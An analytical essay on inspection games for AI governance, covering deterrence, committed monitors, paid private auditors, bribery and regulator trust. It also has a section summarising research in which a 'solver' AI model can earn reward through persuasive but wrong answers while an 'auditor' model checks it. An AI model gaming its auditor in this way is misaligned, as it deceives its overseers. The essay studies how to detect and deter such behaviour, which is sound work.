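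These papers disagree less about the mathematics than about whose payoffs a penalty changes. A law that doubles the fine for skipping safety tests may also persuade the public that skipping them is serious, and then a missed violation would embarrass the monitor more. In the running example, that would raise the monitor's stake and reduce rushing, although the penalty itself would still have no direct effect on rushing. When developers can break the rules in several ways, a penalty can also change which ways they use. This is consistent with Tsebelis's own theorem for larger games, in which a change in one player's payoffs either leaves that player's mixture of actions the same or changes which actions it mixes.

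Tsebelis accepted that a heavier penalty probably reduces violations in the short run, before the police adjust. How long the effect lasts depends on how players adapt. Suppose that developers and monitors belong to large populations, and that each side imitates whichever choice has been doing better. Just after the penalty doubles, a quarter of monitors still inspect, so the expected penalty is 4 and rushing falls. Inspections then look wasteful, so monitors give them up and rushing recovers. In the standard equations for imitation, the share of developers who rush, r, swings above and below 0.2 indefinitely and averages exactly 0.2 over each full cycle. This is because the logarithm of the ratio of inspecting to idle monitors grows at the rate 5r − 1. The ratio returns to its starting value after each cycle, so r must average 1/5.

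Tsebelis was right that imitation leads to the same frequencies, but only on average. In a race that may end within a few years, the first swing matters more than the average over many, and an unexpected rise in penalties just before the most dangerous stage might make developers more careful.

Developers rush more often when inspections can miss a rusher. If an inspection catches a rusher only half the time, the monitor must inspect half the time to keep a developer indifferent about rushing. Each inspection also prevents only half as much loss, so developers rush with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2. Doubling the penalty still changes only the inspection rate. If an inspection caught fewer than one rusher in four, even constant inspections would not deter rushing at a penalty of 8.

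In Avenhaus's model of a disarmament treaty, the inspector loses nothing by checking, and the inspected state obeys the treaty in equilibrium if checks are accurate enough. But if checks sometimes accuse an innocent state, and each false alarm hurts both sides, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium, because the inspector loses something by checking a state that obeys, just as the monitor in the running example loses 1. The state's violation rate rises with the false-alarm rate and does not depend on the penalty.

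The order of moves matters more than Tsebelis suggested. If the monitor could see a developer's choice before acting, it would respond to every rusher, since 1 is less than 5, and nobody would rush. Tsebelis also considered the opposite order, in which a well-organised police force sets its patrols and the public reacts. He argued that police who patrol more than the equilibrium rate will see violations stop and then want to patrol less. This holds if the police can change their patrols after the public reacts, but if they cannot, violations would stay at zero.

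### The value of being bound

Suppose the monitor commits to inspecting each developer with probability 0.26, and the developers know it. A developer that rushes now gains 2 but loses 2.08 on average, so both developers play safe. The monitor's loss falls from 1 to 0.26 per developer, and each developer's payoff rises from 3.2 to 4. All three players are better off, although the inspection rate has barely changed.

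Commitment also makes the penalty useful again. With a penalty of 16, a committed monitor needs to inspect only 13 percent of the time, which halves its cost. Becker's advice to save on police by raising fines works for this monitor. The monitor's stake, which previously determined the rushing rate, no longer affects that rate. An exogenous enforcer is therefore equivalent to a monitor that has already committed, and the deterrence condition gives the rate at which such a monitor has to inspect.

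Michael Maschler worked out this advantage for arms inspections in 1966 and called it inspector leadership. von Stengel extended it to games with many periods and several possible violations. The committed inspector uses the same random schedule it would have used without committing, but the other side now obeys as long as any inspections remain. The other side is indifferent at that schedule, but it obeys because the inspector could remove the indifference by raising the probability of inspection slightly. Leadership also solves Avenhaus's problem with false alarms. An inspector that credibly announces how sensitive its checks will be, and therefore how many false alarms it will accept, gets full compliance where an uncommitted inspector could not.

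Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, proposed modelling AI regulators and AI firms as players in a game where a leader moves first and a follower responds. They cite a general result that a leader does at least as well as it would in any equilibrium with simultaneous moves. To gain that advantage, a regulator must publish its plans before the firms choose theirs, and the firms must believe that it will carry them out.

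Keeping a commitment to inspect is difficult because, once both developers are safe, the monitor saves 1 each time it quietly skips an inspection. Von Stengel suggests that the inspector use a roulette wheel or another random device whose probabilities others can verify. A public lottery to pick which developers to inspect would also work, if somebody can check that the inspections took place. The draw has to come after the developers have made their choices, because a developer that knows it won't be inspected can rush without risk.

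A monitor that expects to operate for a long time may not need a formal bond. Suppose that a public draw requires an inspection with probability 0.25 in each round, and that developers (who are careful when indifferent) can see whether the monitor complies. If it ever skips a required inspection, they stop trusting the draw, and all players return to the mixed equilibrium permanently. Skipping saves the monitor 1 today but raises its expected loss in every later round from 0.25 to 1. With a discount factor δ, the monitor complies if 0.75δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. An inspectorate whose budget comes up for renewal every year, or whose director is about to leave, may well have a lower discount factor.

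*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) shows that a monitor's desire to learn can also commit it to inspecting. The paper opens with New York City, where inspectors of illegally divided housing had found conditions bad enough to order people out on 13 percent of their visits. After analysts began predicting which buildings were dangerous, the figure rose above 70 percent. But a monitor learns only about the places it inspects. In the model, the world switches at random between a risky state, in which chances to break the rules arise, and a safe one, in which they don't. The monitor can't observe the state directly, but a detected violation proves that the state is risky.

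A short-sighted monitor, which inspects only when its current beliefs make an inspection worthwhile, gains nothing from its data in the long run. It stops inspecting when the risk seems low, so it fails to notice when the risk returns. A far-sighted monitor keeps inspecting at a reduced rate because each inspection also provides information. Potential offenders know that it has this extra reason to inspect, so they offend less. The monitor has no formal commitment to inspect, but the value of the information partly substitutes for one.

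The advantage disappears if the offenders can see the same data as the monitor, because they can then adjust to its beliefs at every moment. The monitor can build a reputation only if developers see that inspections happen, but it should hide what it learns from them to preserve the advantage of curiosity.

### Developers who change the violation

In the running example, catching a rusher ends the matter. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study a firm that can respond to a sanction by changing its conduct just enough that the regulator has to detect it again. Their regulator does commit to a detection technology, but sanctions are capped. The game has three kinds of equilibrium: the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises it and then stops, or keeps redesigning the violation indefinitely.

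An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. A firm earns 1 a month from a harmful practice, pays a sanction of 2 each time the regulator recognises it, and can disguise it again for 3. If recognition takes 12 months on average, each disguise brings in 12 and costs 5, including the sanction, so the firm continues. If the regulator buys AI tools that cut the time to 6 months, a disguise still brings in more than it costs, so the harm continues every month and the regulator handles twice as many cases. The firm stops after the first sanction only if recognition takes less than 5 months, and avoids the practice altogether only if recognition takes less than 2.

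Jin and colleagues find the same pattern. AI monitoring can move the firm from endless redesign to harm that ends once the regulator recognises the practice, but only if the regulator's investment crosses a threshold. Below the threshold, more monitoring can add to the workload without reducing total harm. If the firm uses AI to make redesign cheaper, the threshold rises. In the invented example, cutting the cost of a disguise from 3 to 1 means the regulator has to recognise the practice within 3 months instead of 5, so a regulator that had reached 4 months would return to endless case work.

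Human review of what the AI flags adds a further bottleneck. When reviewers are fully occupied, the share of false positives matters as much as how many violations the system detects. A related law article, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, distinguishes detecting an instance of misconduct from recognising a new pattern of it, and argues that agencies have to get quicker at recognising new patterns. It lists phishing, robocalls and investment scams as other areas where offenders keep adapting.

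The deterrence condition leaves this out because it treats a detected violation as solved. For AI developers, the threshold result would apply most directly to shortcuts that are easy to vary, such as training a model to pass one known safety test. It applies less to a secret data centre, which a developer can't cheaply redesign after an inspector finds it.

### A solver and an auditor

The inspection game also arises inside AI systems, when one model does a task and another checks the work. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, modelled a "solver" that can gain reward from a persuasive but wrong answer and an "auditor" that loses some reward by checking it. In their mixed equilibrium, the audit rate is the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the gap between its reward for good work and its payoff when the auditor catches it. The rate of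 good behaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards, which is Tsebelis's result for a pair of AI models.

The running example's numbers fit the formula. If misbehaving gains the solver 2 and the gap is 8, the auditor checks a quarter of the time. If a catch earns the auditor 5 and each check lowers its payoff by 1, the solver behaves well 80 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also penalise the auditor for false alarms, meaning checks of good answers. A penalty of 1 per false alarm would lower the rate of good behaviour from 80 to 67 percent, because the auditor needs more misbehaviour before checking is worthwhile. A designer who uses this penalty to reduce needless checks therefore also gets more errors.

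Language model training does not necessarily end at that equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues note that the mixed equilibrium is not generally stable, so a pair of models that learn gradually may drift away from it. They let a controller change the rewards during training instead of looking for one ideal set, aiming to keep the pair close to a state in which the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely needs to check.

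They tested this on a small coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver either wrote a program or declined the task, and the auditor either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. After each round of training, the controller chose among eight reward schemes, favouring those that had worked best on held-out problems. Wrong programs fell from 0.619 to 0.286 of all responses, including declined tasks. The share ended at about 0.6 with two fixed reward schemes and at 0.622 when the solver trained alone.

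On a separate coding benchmark, the trained solver's rate of wrong attempts was 0.57, compared with 0.84 for one of the fixed schemes. Part of that difference came from declining more tasks, and the trained solver solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run. The experiment compared adjustable rewards with fixed ones, so it supports changing the rewards over time but does not isolate the effect of a heavier penalty. The controller could also rewrite the auditor's rewards after every round, which few governments can do with their inspectors.

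## Which rewards make a self-interested monitor do its job?

In the running example, the monitor inspects because it loses 5 when it misses a violation. A public agency may suffer such a loss through scandal. A private firm that inspects developers for a fee will suffer one only if its contract imposes it, so the terms of its pay determine how carefully it inspects.

In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield suggested "regulatory markets" for AI, in which a government sets safety targets, licenses private regulators and makes every developer hire one. They expected competition to push the regulators towards cheaper and better ways of testing AI systems. Recent proposals call such firms independent verification organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats their financial independence as one of four main questions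 and covers ways to separate those who pay for an evaluation from those who carry it out.

### Monitors for hire

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) worked out which kinds of pay would make such a market function. They added a population of private regulators, as monitors, to Han and colleagues' race for AI supremacy. Each monitor moves first and chooses its quality. A high-quality monitor invests in expensive staff and tools and catches a rushing developer with probability 0.6, while a low-quality monitor catches nobody. Without outside support, a high-quality monitor loses 1 per developer and a low-quality one breaks even. Bova and colleagues attribute this gap to the scarce talent that thorough technical audits need, and to the likelihood that developers would pay more to a monitor they expect to judge them favourably.

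Developers see the monitor's quality before they choose whether to rush. Some are always safe, some always rush, and conditional developers are safe under a high-quality monitor and rush under a low-quality one. A rusher that gets caught must slow to half the speed of a safe developer, which threatens its chance of the final prize, whereas exposure in the original race cost a developer only its current revenue.

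In the main example, the prize is worth 100 per round, safety costs 1, rushers move 1.5 times as fast as careful developers, and a rusher that nobody catches has a 60 percent chance of disaster. The table gives a developer's average payoff per round.

| Developer's choice | Low-quality monitor, safe rival | Low-quality monitor, rushing rival | High-quality monitor, safe rival | High-quality monitor, rushing rival |
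|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| Rush | 60 | 30 | 44 | 25.2 |

(The printed formula for a lone rusher omits its extra speed, which these figures restore to match the original race. Without it, 60 becomes 40 and 44 becomes 36, but imitation leads to the same behaviour.)

Under a low-quality monitor, rushing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, and both developers end up with 30 instead of 49. Under a high-quality monitor, being safe gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. With these numbers, any detection probability above about 0.43 would have the same effect. The government therefore only has to get monitors to choose high quality. But it can't tell high-quality monitors from low-quality ones, and a flat fee for every monitor would leave low quality more profitable.

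### Why a bounty fails

One remedy is a bounty, which the government pays only when a monitor catches a violation. Bova and colleagues compared this with a "vigilant incentive", which the government always pays but takes back if the monitor misses a violation. The table gives the monitor's payoff when either payment is 1.2 per developer.

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant pay, high quality | Vigilant pay, low quality |
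|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always rush | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting with whoever moves last. In this game the developers move last, and the earlier table shows that their best response is to be conditional. A monitor that foresees this compares the two entries in the bottom row. If it chooses high quality, the developers are careful, so it catches nobody and loses 1. If it chooses low quality, both developers rush and the monitor breaks even. It therefore chooses low quality.

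A larger bounty doesn't help. Even with a bounty of 1,000 per catch, a high-quality monitor would have nobody to catch and would still lose 1. In a market where everyone rushed, a bounty above 1.67 would make investment worthwhile, but only until developers noticed the better monitors and became careful, leaving no violations to catch. If low-quality monitors occasionally caught someone, the problem would get worse, because only they would face developers who rush.

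Bova and colleagues simulated 50 monitors and 50 developers who copy whoever is doing better. In the long run, no monitor invested in quality under the bounty, and developers behaved as if there were no monitors. Bova and colleagues compared the complacency that follows successful deterrence to that of the credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis.

A bounty for each catch fails completely only if developers can see the monitor's effort and adjust to it. Suppose the monitor in the running example received 5 for each catch instead of losing 5 for each miss. If the monitor and the developers choose at the same time, the monitor is still indifferent about inspecting when developers rush one time in five, so the equilibrium is the same as before. Developers can plausibly observe and adjust to standing capacity, since they will soon learn whether their evaluator employs competent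 engineers, but they are less likely to be able to do so with a surprise inspection.

Visibility helped the monitor that could commit to inspecting, because its stake in preventing violations remained when developers became careful. A monitor that depends on bounties has the opposite interest and would rather look weak. Alongside their formal result, Bova and colleagues object that such a monitor may be tempted to invent or exaggerate violations when developers are careful. They also warn that a bounty can arise by accident, for example if a ratings scheme gives its highest scores, and thus the best future contracts, to auditors who report the most violations.

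The journal version, *Both eyes open* (2024), distinguishes this failed scheme from the bug bounties that technology companies pay to outside researchers who find security flaws. A company offers those rewards itself and is usually not punished when someone claims one, so it has little reason to hide flaws from a skilled researcher. If a regulator used the reports to punish companies, bug bounties would start to resemble the failed scheme.

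### Pay that a monitor can lose

Vigilant pay reverses the bottom row of the table. A high-quality monitor keeps its payment because its developers are careful, and earns 1.2 − 1, or 0.2. A low-quality monitor misses violations, has to return the payment, and earns 0. The monitor now does better by choosing high quality, and both developers are careful.

If the high-quality monitor's profit without support is r_h, the low-quality monitor's is r_l, and the low-quality monitor catches a rusher with probability p_l, the payment g must satisfy

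g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²).

With r_l = 0 and r_h = −1, a monitor gives up a profit of 1 by investing in quality. If low-quality monitors catch no rushers (p_l = 0), the payment g must exceed 1 to make that investment worthwhile. If they caught 30 percent of rushers, g would have to exceed about 1.10. The condition uses the square of p_l because two developers race each other, which fits a monitor that keeps its pay only if it catches both.

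In the simulations, many monitors chose high quality in the dilemma zone (the range of risk where developers rush although they would all gain from care), but some did not. This is because, as the top row of the table shows, a low-quality monitor keeps the full 1.2 when developers are safe out of habit, while a high-quality one keeps only 0.2. Habitual and conditional developers behave identically under a good monitor, so imitation favours neither and the population can drift towards habit. Monitors then switch to low quality, and some developers start to rush again. Recovery also depends on drift. Under bad monitors, conditional developers behave like those who always rush, so their share can grow by chance. Once enough developers are conditional, high quality again earns monitors more.

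A larger payment might shorten these lapses by making high-quality monitoring worthwhile even when developers always rush. The 2024 version reports that a payment of 2 is enough, but its payoff table contradicts this. A high-quality monitor facing two determined rushers catches both with probability 0.36, so a payment of 2 gives it an expected payoff of −1 + 2 × 0.36, or −0.28. The payment would have to exceed 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

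Mixing the schemes weakens vigilant pay. In the 2024 simulations, turning a tenth of the money into a bounty did little damage, but turning a fifth into one destroyed the market. This is because, under the payoffs in the table, a high-quality monitor facing conditional developers collects only the vigilant part of the 1.2, which covers its loss of 1 only if the bounty is less than a sixth of the total.

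All these results assume that the government learns of every violation a monitor misses. If it discovers only a fraction q of them, a low-quality monitor keeps its payment with probability 1 − q, and high quality is worthwhile only if g exceeds 1/q. The payment must exceed 2 if half of all misses come to light, and 10 if a tenth do. Vigilant pay therefore works much better for a shortcut that causes visible accidents within months than for one whose harm takes years to appear. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs a government able to watch developers independently. In their model, that government has no budget to protect and always takes its money back when it discovers a miss, so it is an exogenous enforcer one level above the monitors.

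Vigilant pay is also more expensive than a bounty, since the government pays for every careful developer. Monitors may dislike it too, because a high-quality monitor loses its payment 64 percent of the time when developers rush anyway, and few firms would want a business that one missed violation could end. The 2024 version tests a penalty for negligent monitors on top of the lost payment. A heavy enough penalty drove out low-quality monitoring at all but the lowest risks of disaster, but if good monitors were often penalized too, nobody would enter the market. Under either scheme, a developer could still pay the monitor more than the government does, which Bova and colleagues acknowledge but don't model.

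### A fixed regulator against a market

Bova and colleagues also replaced the market with a government regulator that catches rushers with a fixed probability of 0.6. This puts an exogenous and an endogenous monitor into the same race, so any difference in the results comes from how the monitor is modelled.

The fixed regulator did better in the dilemma zone. It never lapses, so it deterred every developer from rushing, while some still rushed under the market. The market did better at lower risks, where the developers' combined payoff is highest if they rush. Bova and colleagues write that markets do better "because they can fail." At these risks, the fixed regulator kept catching and slowing rushers, which the paper counts as over-regulation. Private monitors mostly stopped investing, because they could neither deter the rushers nor catch them all, and so could not keep their pay.

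They conclude that a market handles uncertainty better, since a government can rarely know in advance how dangerous a new technology is. That conclusion depends on how common low-risk cases are. Their welfare average gives equal weight to every level of risk and every speed advantage from 1 to 5. With the thresholds from Han and colleagues' race, rushing is best for the developers in about 60 percent of that range, and only about 27 percent falls in the dilemma zone. An evaluator who thinks high risks are more likely would rate the regulator that never lapses more highly.

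The welfare measure, which like Han and colleagues' initially counts only the developers' payoffs, matters even more. Bova and colleagues illustrate their model by supposing that language models carry a disaster risk of around 50 percent and that skipping safety makes development four times as fast. The dilemma zone then runs from 75 to 92 percent. Because the 50 percent risk falls below that zone, their model favors leaving developers alone. When they add harm to outsiders worth 20 percent of the benefit of having the technology as early as possible, over-regulation is no longer an important concern. On that assumption, the fixed regulator's persistence looks more like an advantage.

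The comparison also favours the government regulator in one respect, because it exempts the regulator from the incentives that make private monitors lapse. A real agency has a budget and a workload. If the model gave the regulator payoffs, it might lapse too, and its lapses might not fall mainly where risks are low, as those of private monitors do.

### Users who hold back their trust

In Bova and colleagues' market, the government withdraws the monitor's pay. If the monitor's income depended on customers' trust, customers could withdraw it instead. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) studied this in a game with three populations: users who adopt or refuse an AI product, developers who make it safe or unsafe, and regulators who enforce the rules or stay idle.

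When a user adopts, the developer and the regulator each earn 4. The regulator's share could come from taxes on sales. Making the product safe costs the developer 0.5, and an enforcing regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5, so enforcement would deter unsafe development. A safe product is worth 4 to the user. An unsafe one is worth a fraction μ of that, as in Bashir and colleagues' model. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5 or 5, depending on the scenario, plus 0.5 for each punishment.

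In the baseline, regulators never enforce. They earn 4 per adoption whether they enforce or not, so enforcing only lowers their payoff, and raising the fine changes nothing. Everybody adopts unsafe products if they are still useful, and nobody adopts if they are harmful.

Alalawi and colleagues then gave regulators a reward for catching unsafe developers, which is again a bounty. Suppose the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5, enforcement costs 0.5 and every user adopts. The model then reduces to the inspection game. Developers are indifferent about rushing when a third of regulators enforce (0.5/1.5), and regulators are indifferent about enforcing when a third of developers rush (0.5/1.5). Imitation makes both shares cycle, as in the running example. The bounty has an effect in this game because regulators and developers choose at the same time, so developers can't adjust to a regulator's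 effort before they act.

In the third version, users trust conditionally, refusing any product whose regulator has a record of idleness. An idle regulator therefore earns nothing, while an enforcing one earns 4 from each user who trusts it. If enforcement costs 0.5, the regulator gains by enforcing, and the state in which users adopt, developers are safe and regulators enforce becomes stable. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses by enforcing even when users trust it, and that state is no longer stable.

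The table lists the stable states in which every member of a population does the same thing, recalculated from the game's payoffs.

| Version of the game | Unsafe products still useful (μ above 0) | Unsafe products harmful (μ below 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | Users adopt, developers rush, regulators idle | Users refuse, developers rush, regulators idle |
| Reward exceeds punishment cost by 1.5; enforcement costs 0.5 | None; the populations cycle | Users refuse, developers rush, regulators idle |
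| Conditional trust; enforcement costs 0.5 | Users adopt, developers safe, regulators enforce | Users adopt, developers safe, regulators enforce |
| Conditional trust; enforcement costs 5 | None with enforcement | None with enforcement |

The 2024 preprint differs from the second row. For harmful products, it also lists as stable a state in which users adopt, developers are safe and regulators are idle. By its own formula, this state is unstable, because a small group of unsafe developers would grow at rate c_P = 0.5, the cost of safety, which they save without being fined. The mistake matters for policy because the claim would mean that developers could stay safe after enforcement stopped.

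Conditional trust can fail to motivate regulators even when enforcement is cheap. If all developers are unsafe and there is no reward for catching them, an enforcing regulator earns 3.5 from each trusting user after punishment costs and spends 0.5 on enforcement, so it gains only if more than one user in seven is prepared to trust it. Below that share, regulators have no reason to start enforcing, and users have no reason to trust them while they don't.

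When enforcement is expensive, conditional trust can leave users worse off. No regulator finds it worthwhile to earn a good record, so users refuse imperfect products that would have brought them some benefit. A reward above 1.5 per catch brings enforcement back for a while, but it also brings back the cycles. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are realistic for the most advanced AI systems, whose evaluators compete with developers for computing power and skilled staff. They therefore recommend public subsidies for evaluation. In their game, a subsidy that brought the regulator's cost below 4 would restore the good state.

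### Language models in the three roles

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* had language models play this game instead of simulated imitators. Three copies of one model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, took the roles of user, developer and regulator. They knew the payoffs but could not communicate. The experimenters varied the regulator's reward, the cost of enforcement (0.5 or 5) and the harm from unsafe products, and ran the game for either one round or ten.

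In single games, the two models reacted to conditional trust in opposite ways. Without it, when users had no information about regulators, GPT-4o users mostly refused the product, although GPT-4o regulators enforced more often as the reward rose. Conditional trust made GPT-4o agents more trusting and more compliant, broadly as the theory predicts when the enforcement cost is low. Mistral Large agents tended to adopt, comply and enforce without conditional trust. With it, users settled on refusing the product, developers on unsafe development and regulators on not enforcing, even when the enforcement cost was only 0.5.

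Repeating the game changed the results again. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while cooperation among Mistral Large agents dipped and recovered. The experimenters also gave one agent at a time a personality, such as a strict regulator or a risk-taking user, in a version with conditional trust where enforcement reduced regulators' payoffs only slightly and unsafe products were harmful. With both language models, nearly all of these games ended with users refusing, developers rushing and regulators idle, although the evolutionary model has a stable good state under the same conditions.

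This is weak evidence about how human regulators would behave. The experimenters suggest that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes from their training data, including public distrust of institutions, but they did not test this. Both models are old by current standards. The disagreement between the models is the more useful result, because anyone who uses language models to predict the effect of a regulatory scheme, or to help run one, could get opposite advice by changing the model.

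### Where users get their information

Conditional trust works only if users can learn what regulators or developers do. In May 2024, users discovered that Google's AI search feature had recommended putting glue on pizza, and after widespread coverage Google adjusted the feature. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) asked in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* whether such coverage could replace formal regulation.

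The game has users and developers but no regulator. Users can adopt everything, refuse everything, follow a free news source that is right half the time, or pay for a good one that is right with probability q. The news sources are exogenous, meaning their accuracy and price are fixed. In one of the main examples, q is 0.9, a developer earns 0.4 from each adoption, and safety costs 0.2. If every user follows the good source, a safe developer sells to 90 percent of them and an unsafe one to 10 percent. Safety therefore adds 0.32 in revenue, which is more than it costs.

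But users don't all keep following the good source. Following it lowers a user's payoff by 0.05 per decision, while adopting a safe product adds 0.4 and adopting an unsafe one subtracts 0.8. Once more than about 88 percent of developers are safe, users do better by adopting everything without checking. Unsafe developers then exploit them until following the source is worthwhile again. Safe development persists through these cycles but never reaches a stable state.

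It can also fail altogether. With the same numbers, a population that started with half its developers safe went into lasting cycles, while one that started with 45 percent safe ended with no safe developers and no users. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6 percent of them ended in that collapse. Smaller simulated populations, in which players occasionally try a new strategy at random, could escape it. These results, like those of Bashir and colleagues, apply only to harms that users can avoid by refusing the product.

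Journalists have incentives too. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, who either pay to investigate or guess, to the game of users, developers and regulators. It first models commentators who always report accurately, then commentators who choose whether to investigate.

When commentators were assumed to report accurately on developers, users followed the reports, developers became safe and regulators did not enforce because there was no need. When commentators were instead assumed to report accurately on regulators, users kept their trust, developers stayed safe and regulators enforced in most cases, with exceptions when enforcement was very expensive. When commentators could choose whether to investigate, these results held only if commentators had a reason to do so. Suppose a commentator gains 1 in reputation from a correct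 recommendation and loses 1 from a wrong one, and that guesses are wrong half the time. If every user follows the commentators, investigating is worth 1 more than guessing, so commentators investigate at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5. Raising the reward for accuracy from 1 to 5 increases that difference to 3, which is still less than 5. In the simulations, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when both the reward for accuracy and the damage from errors were small.

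Balabanova and colleagues' conditions favour investigating developers directly. This requires only that a developer loses more from having no customers than it spends on safety, and that investigating is profitable. Investigating regulators also requires that regulators earn more from adoption than they spend on enforcement, and that fines exceed the cost of safety. But the model assumes both kinds of investigation cost the same, when a journalist can find out fairly easily whether an agency carries out inspections, while a skipped safety test inside a laboratory may never reach the press.

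### An audit that checks for the wrong thing

The schemes so far reward a monitor for looking carefully and assume that it is looking for the right things. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) instead leaves out regulators, holds the audit fixed and studies whether customers would choose an audited AI system over an unaudited one.

In his story, a village has two genies, which stand for AI systems. One seeks approval, so it makes each villager feel that a wish has come true and leaves other villagers to bear any harm. The other audits each wish for likely harm, and may alter or refuse it. Villagers find it less helpful, but they talk to one another, and the village gradually builds a shared memory of the harm. Meanwhile, a common stock of resources shrinks and never recovers.

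Lewis-Sandy proved that, under certain assumptions about how readily villagers come to heed one another's experience, the audited genie almost certainly takes over if its adoption is above a critical level, provided the community has few enough independent sources of experience for this to happen before the resources run out. Below that level, the village drifts back to the approval-seeking genie.

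Takeover doesn't guarantee that the village is better off. The audit's weights for different kinds of harm may not match what the villagers value, and it may miss harm that appears after its time horizon. Once everyone uses the audited genie, the village stays with it, even if the audit is wrong. Paid monitors have the same weakness. In Bova and colleagues' market, the government sets the targets, so a monitor on vigilant pay would check a badly chosen target as diligently as a good one.

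## What if the monitor takes bribes or extorts money?

A monitor that inspects carefully can still take bribes to hide what it finds. Suppose the monitor in the running example has caught a developer rushing. The developer would lose 8 if reported, so it would pay up to 8 to prevent the report. By not reporting, the monitor gives up any reward for doing so and risks a sanction if somebody finds out. If the reward and the expected sanction add up to less than 8, some bribe will leave both better off.

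If a quarter of hidden reports come to light and each one then costs the monitor 20, hiding a report costs the monitor 5 on average. With a penalty of 8, the reward for a report must therefore be at least 3 to deter bribery. If the penalty doubles to 16, the developer would pay a bribe of up to 16, and the reward must rise to 11. In general, the reward must be at least F − h, where F is the penalty and h is the monitor's expected sanction for hiding a report, so a harsher penalty makes the monitor easier to bribe unless the reward or the sanction also rises.

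This assumes that the developer is safe once it has paid. If the enforcer reopens the case whenever a hidden report is discovered, a bribe gives the developer only a three-in-four chance of escaping the penalty, so the bribe is worth 6 to it instead of 8. The reward then needs to be only 1, or 7 with the doubled penalty.

Bribery doesn't always remove deterrence, because a developer that pays a bribe still loses something when caught. With a detection probability of 0.25, a developer will rush unless it expects to lose at least 8 when caught. If there is no reward, the monitor would accept any bribe above 5. A developer that can bargain the bribe down to that minimum loses 1.25 on average by rushing and gains 2. Raising the official penalty to 16, or even 800, doesn't change this, because the monitor would still accept 5. If the two sides split the difference, a penalty of 8 leads to a bribe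 of 6.5, which is too small to deter rushing, while a penalty of 16 leads to a bribe of 10.5, which is large enough. A harsher penalty therefore helps against a corrupt monitor only if the monitor can bargain for more than its minimum.

### When reports pay too well

A reward for reports tempts the monitor to invent violations. If the reward is 3, a monitor that inspects a careful developer earns 3 by inventing a violation and nothing by telling the truth. To prevent this, the expected sanction for a false report must be at least as large as the reward. If a quarter of false reports are detected, the sanction must be at least 12 for a reward of 3 and at least 44 for a reward of 11.

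The monitor can extort money without filing a false report, by showing the developer a forged one and asking for payment to drop it. If the enforcer overturns a quarter of false reports and returns the penalty, a false report costs the developer 6 on average, so the developer would pay up to 6 to avoid one. The threat is credible only if the monitor would gain by filing the report after the developer refuses to pay, and the sanction that prevents false reports removes that gain.

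Extortion also weakens the incentive to be careful. If an inspection costs a careful developer 6 and a rusher 8, being careful saves 2 per inspection. At a detection probability of 0.25, the average saving is 0.5, less than the 2 a developer gains by rushing.

The reward must therefore be large enough to keep the monitor from hiding violations and small enough to keep it from inventing them. A reward can do both only if the expected sanctions for hiding and inventing add up to at least the penalty F. The table keeps the expected sanction for hiding at 5 and assumes that a quarter of false reports are discovered. In each row, the expected penalty for rushing is 2.

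| Penalty | Detection probability | Smallest reward for a report | Smallest sanction for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 3 | 12 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 11 | 44 |
| 800 | 0.0025 | 795 | 3,180 |

The last row shows Becker's cheapest enforcer, which rarely inspects but imposes ruinous penalties. It saves on inspections but needs a monitor that can resist a bribe of almost 800 and has more than 3,000 to lose. In the first row, halving the penalty and inspecting twice as often costs an extra 0.25 per developer, but the monitor needs no reward, because the developer would pay at most 4 for its silence and staying silent costs the monitor 5.

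A designer could also drop the reward and raise the sanction for hiding a violation to 32. If someone other than the monitor discovers a quarter of the violations it hides, the expected sanction is 8. This removes the incentive to invent violations, but it works only if that discovery rate holds and the monitor has 32 to lose.

### Tirole's supervisor

The economist Jean Tirole set out the standard model of this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). It has a principal, such as the owner of a firm, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent. The agent knows how productive it is, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof of this. The supervisor can hide the proof but cannot forge it, and can make a secret deal with the agent before reporting to the principal.

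In an invented example, a worker's task is equally likely to be hard or easy. The worker must be paid at least 10 to do a hard task and 4 to do an easy one. Without evidence of which it is, the owner has to pay 10 to be sure the work gets done. When the task is easy, the foreman finds proof of this half the time, which lets the owner pay only 4. The worker would therefore give the foreman up to 6 to hide the proof. When the task is hard, the worker is happy for the foreman to prove it. A foreman who gets no reward from the owner would therefore pass on only the evidence that helps the worker.

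The owner can prevent the deal by paying the foreman 6 for proof that the task is easy. The proof saves the owner exactly 6, so the reward uses up the whole saving. But the foreman earns the reward a quarter of the time, or 1.5 on average, so the owner can cut the foreman's fixed wage by up to 1.5. A foreman who dislikes an uncertain income will accept only a smaller cut, and the shortfall from 1.5 is what the possibility of collusion costs the owner.

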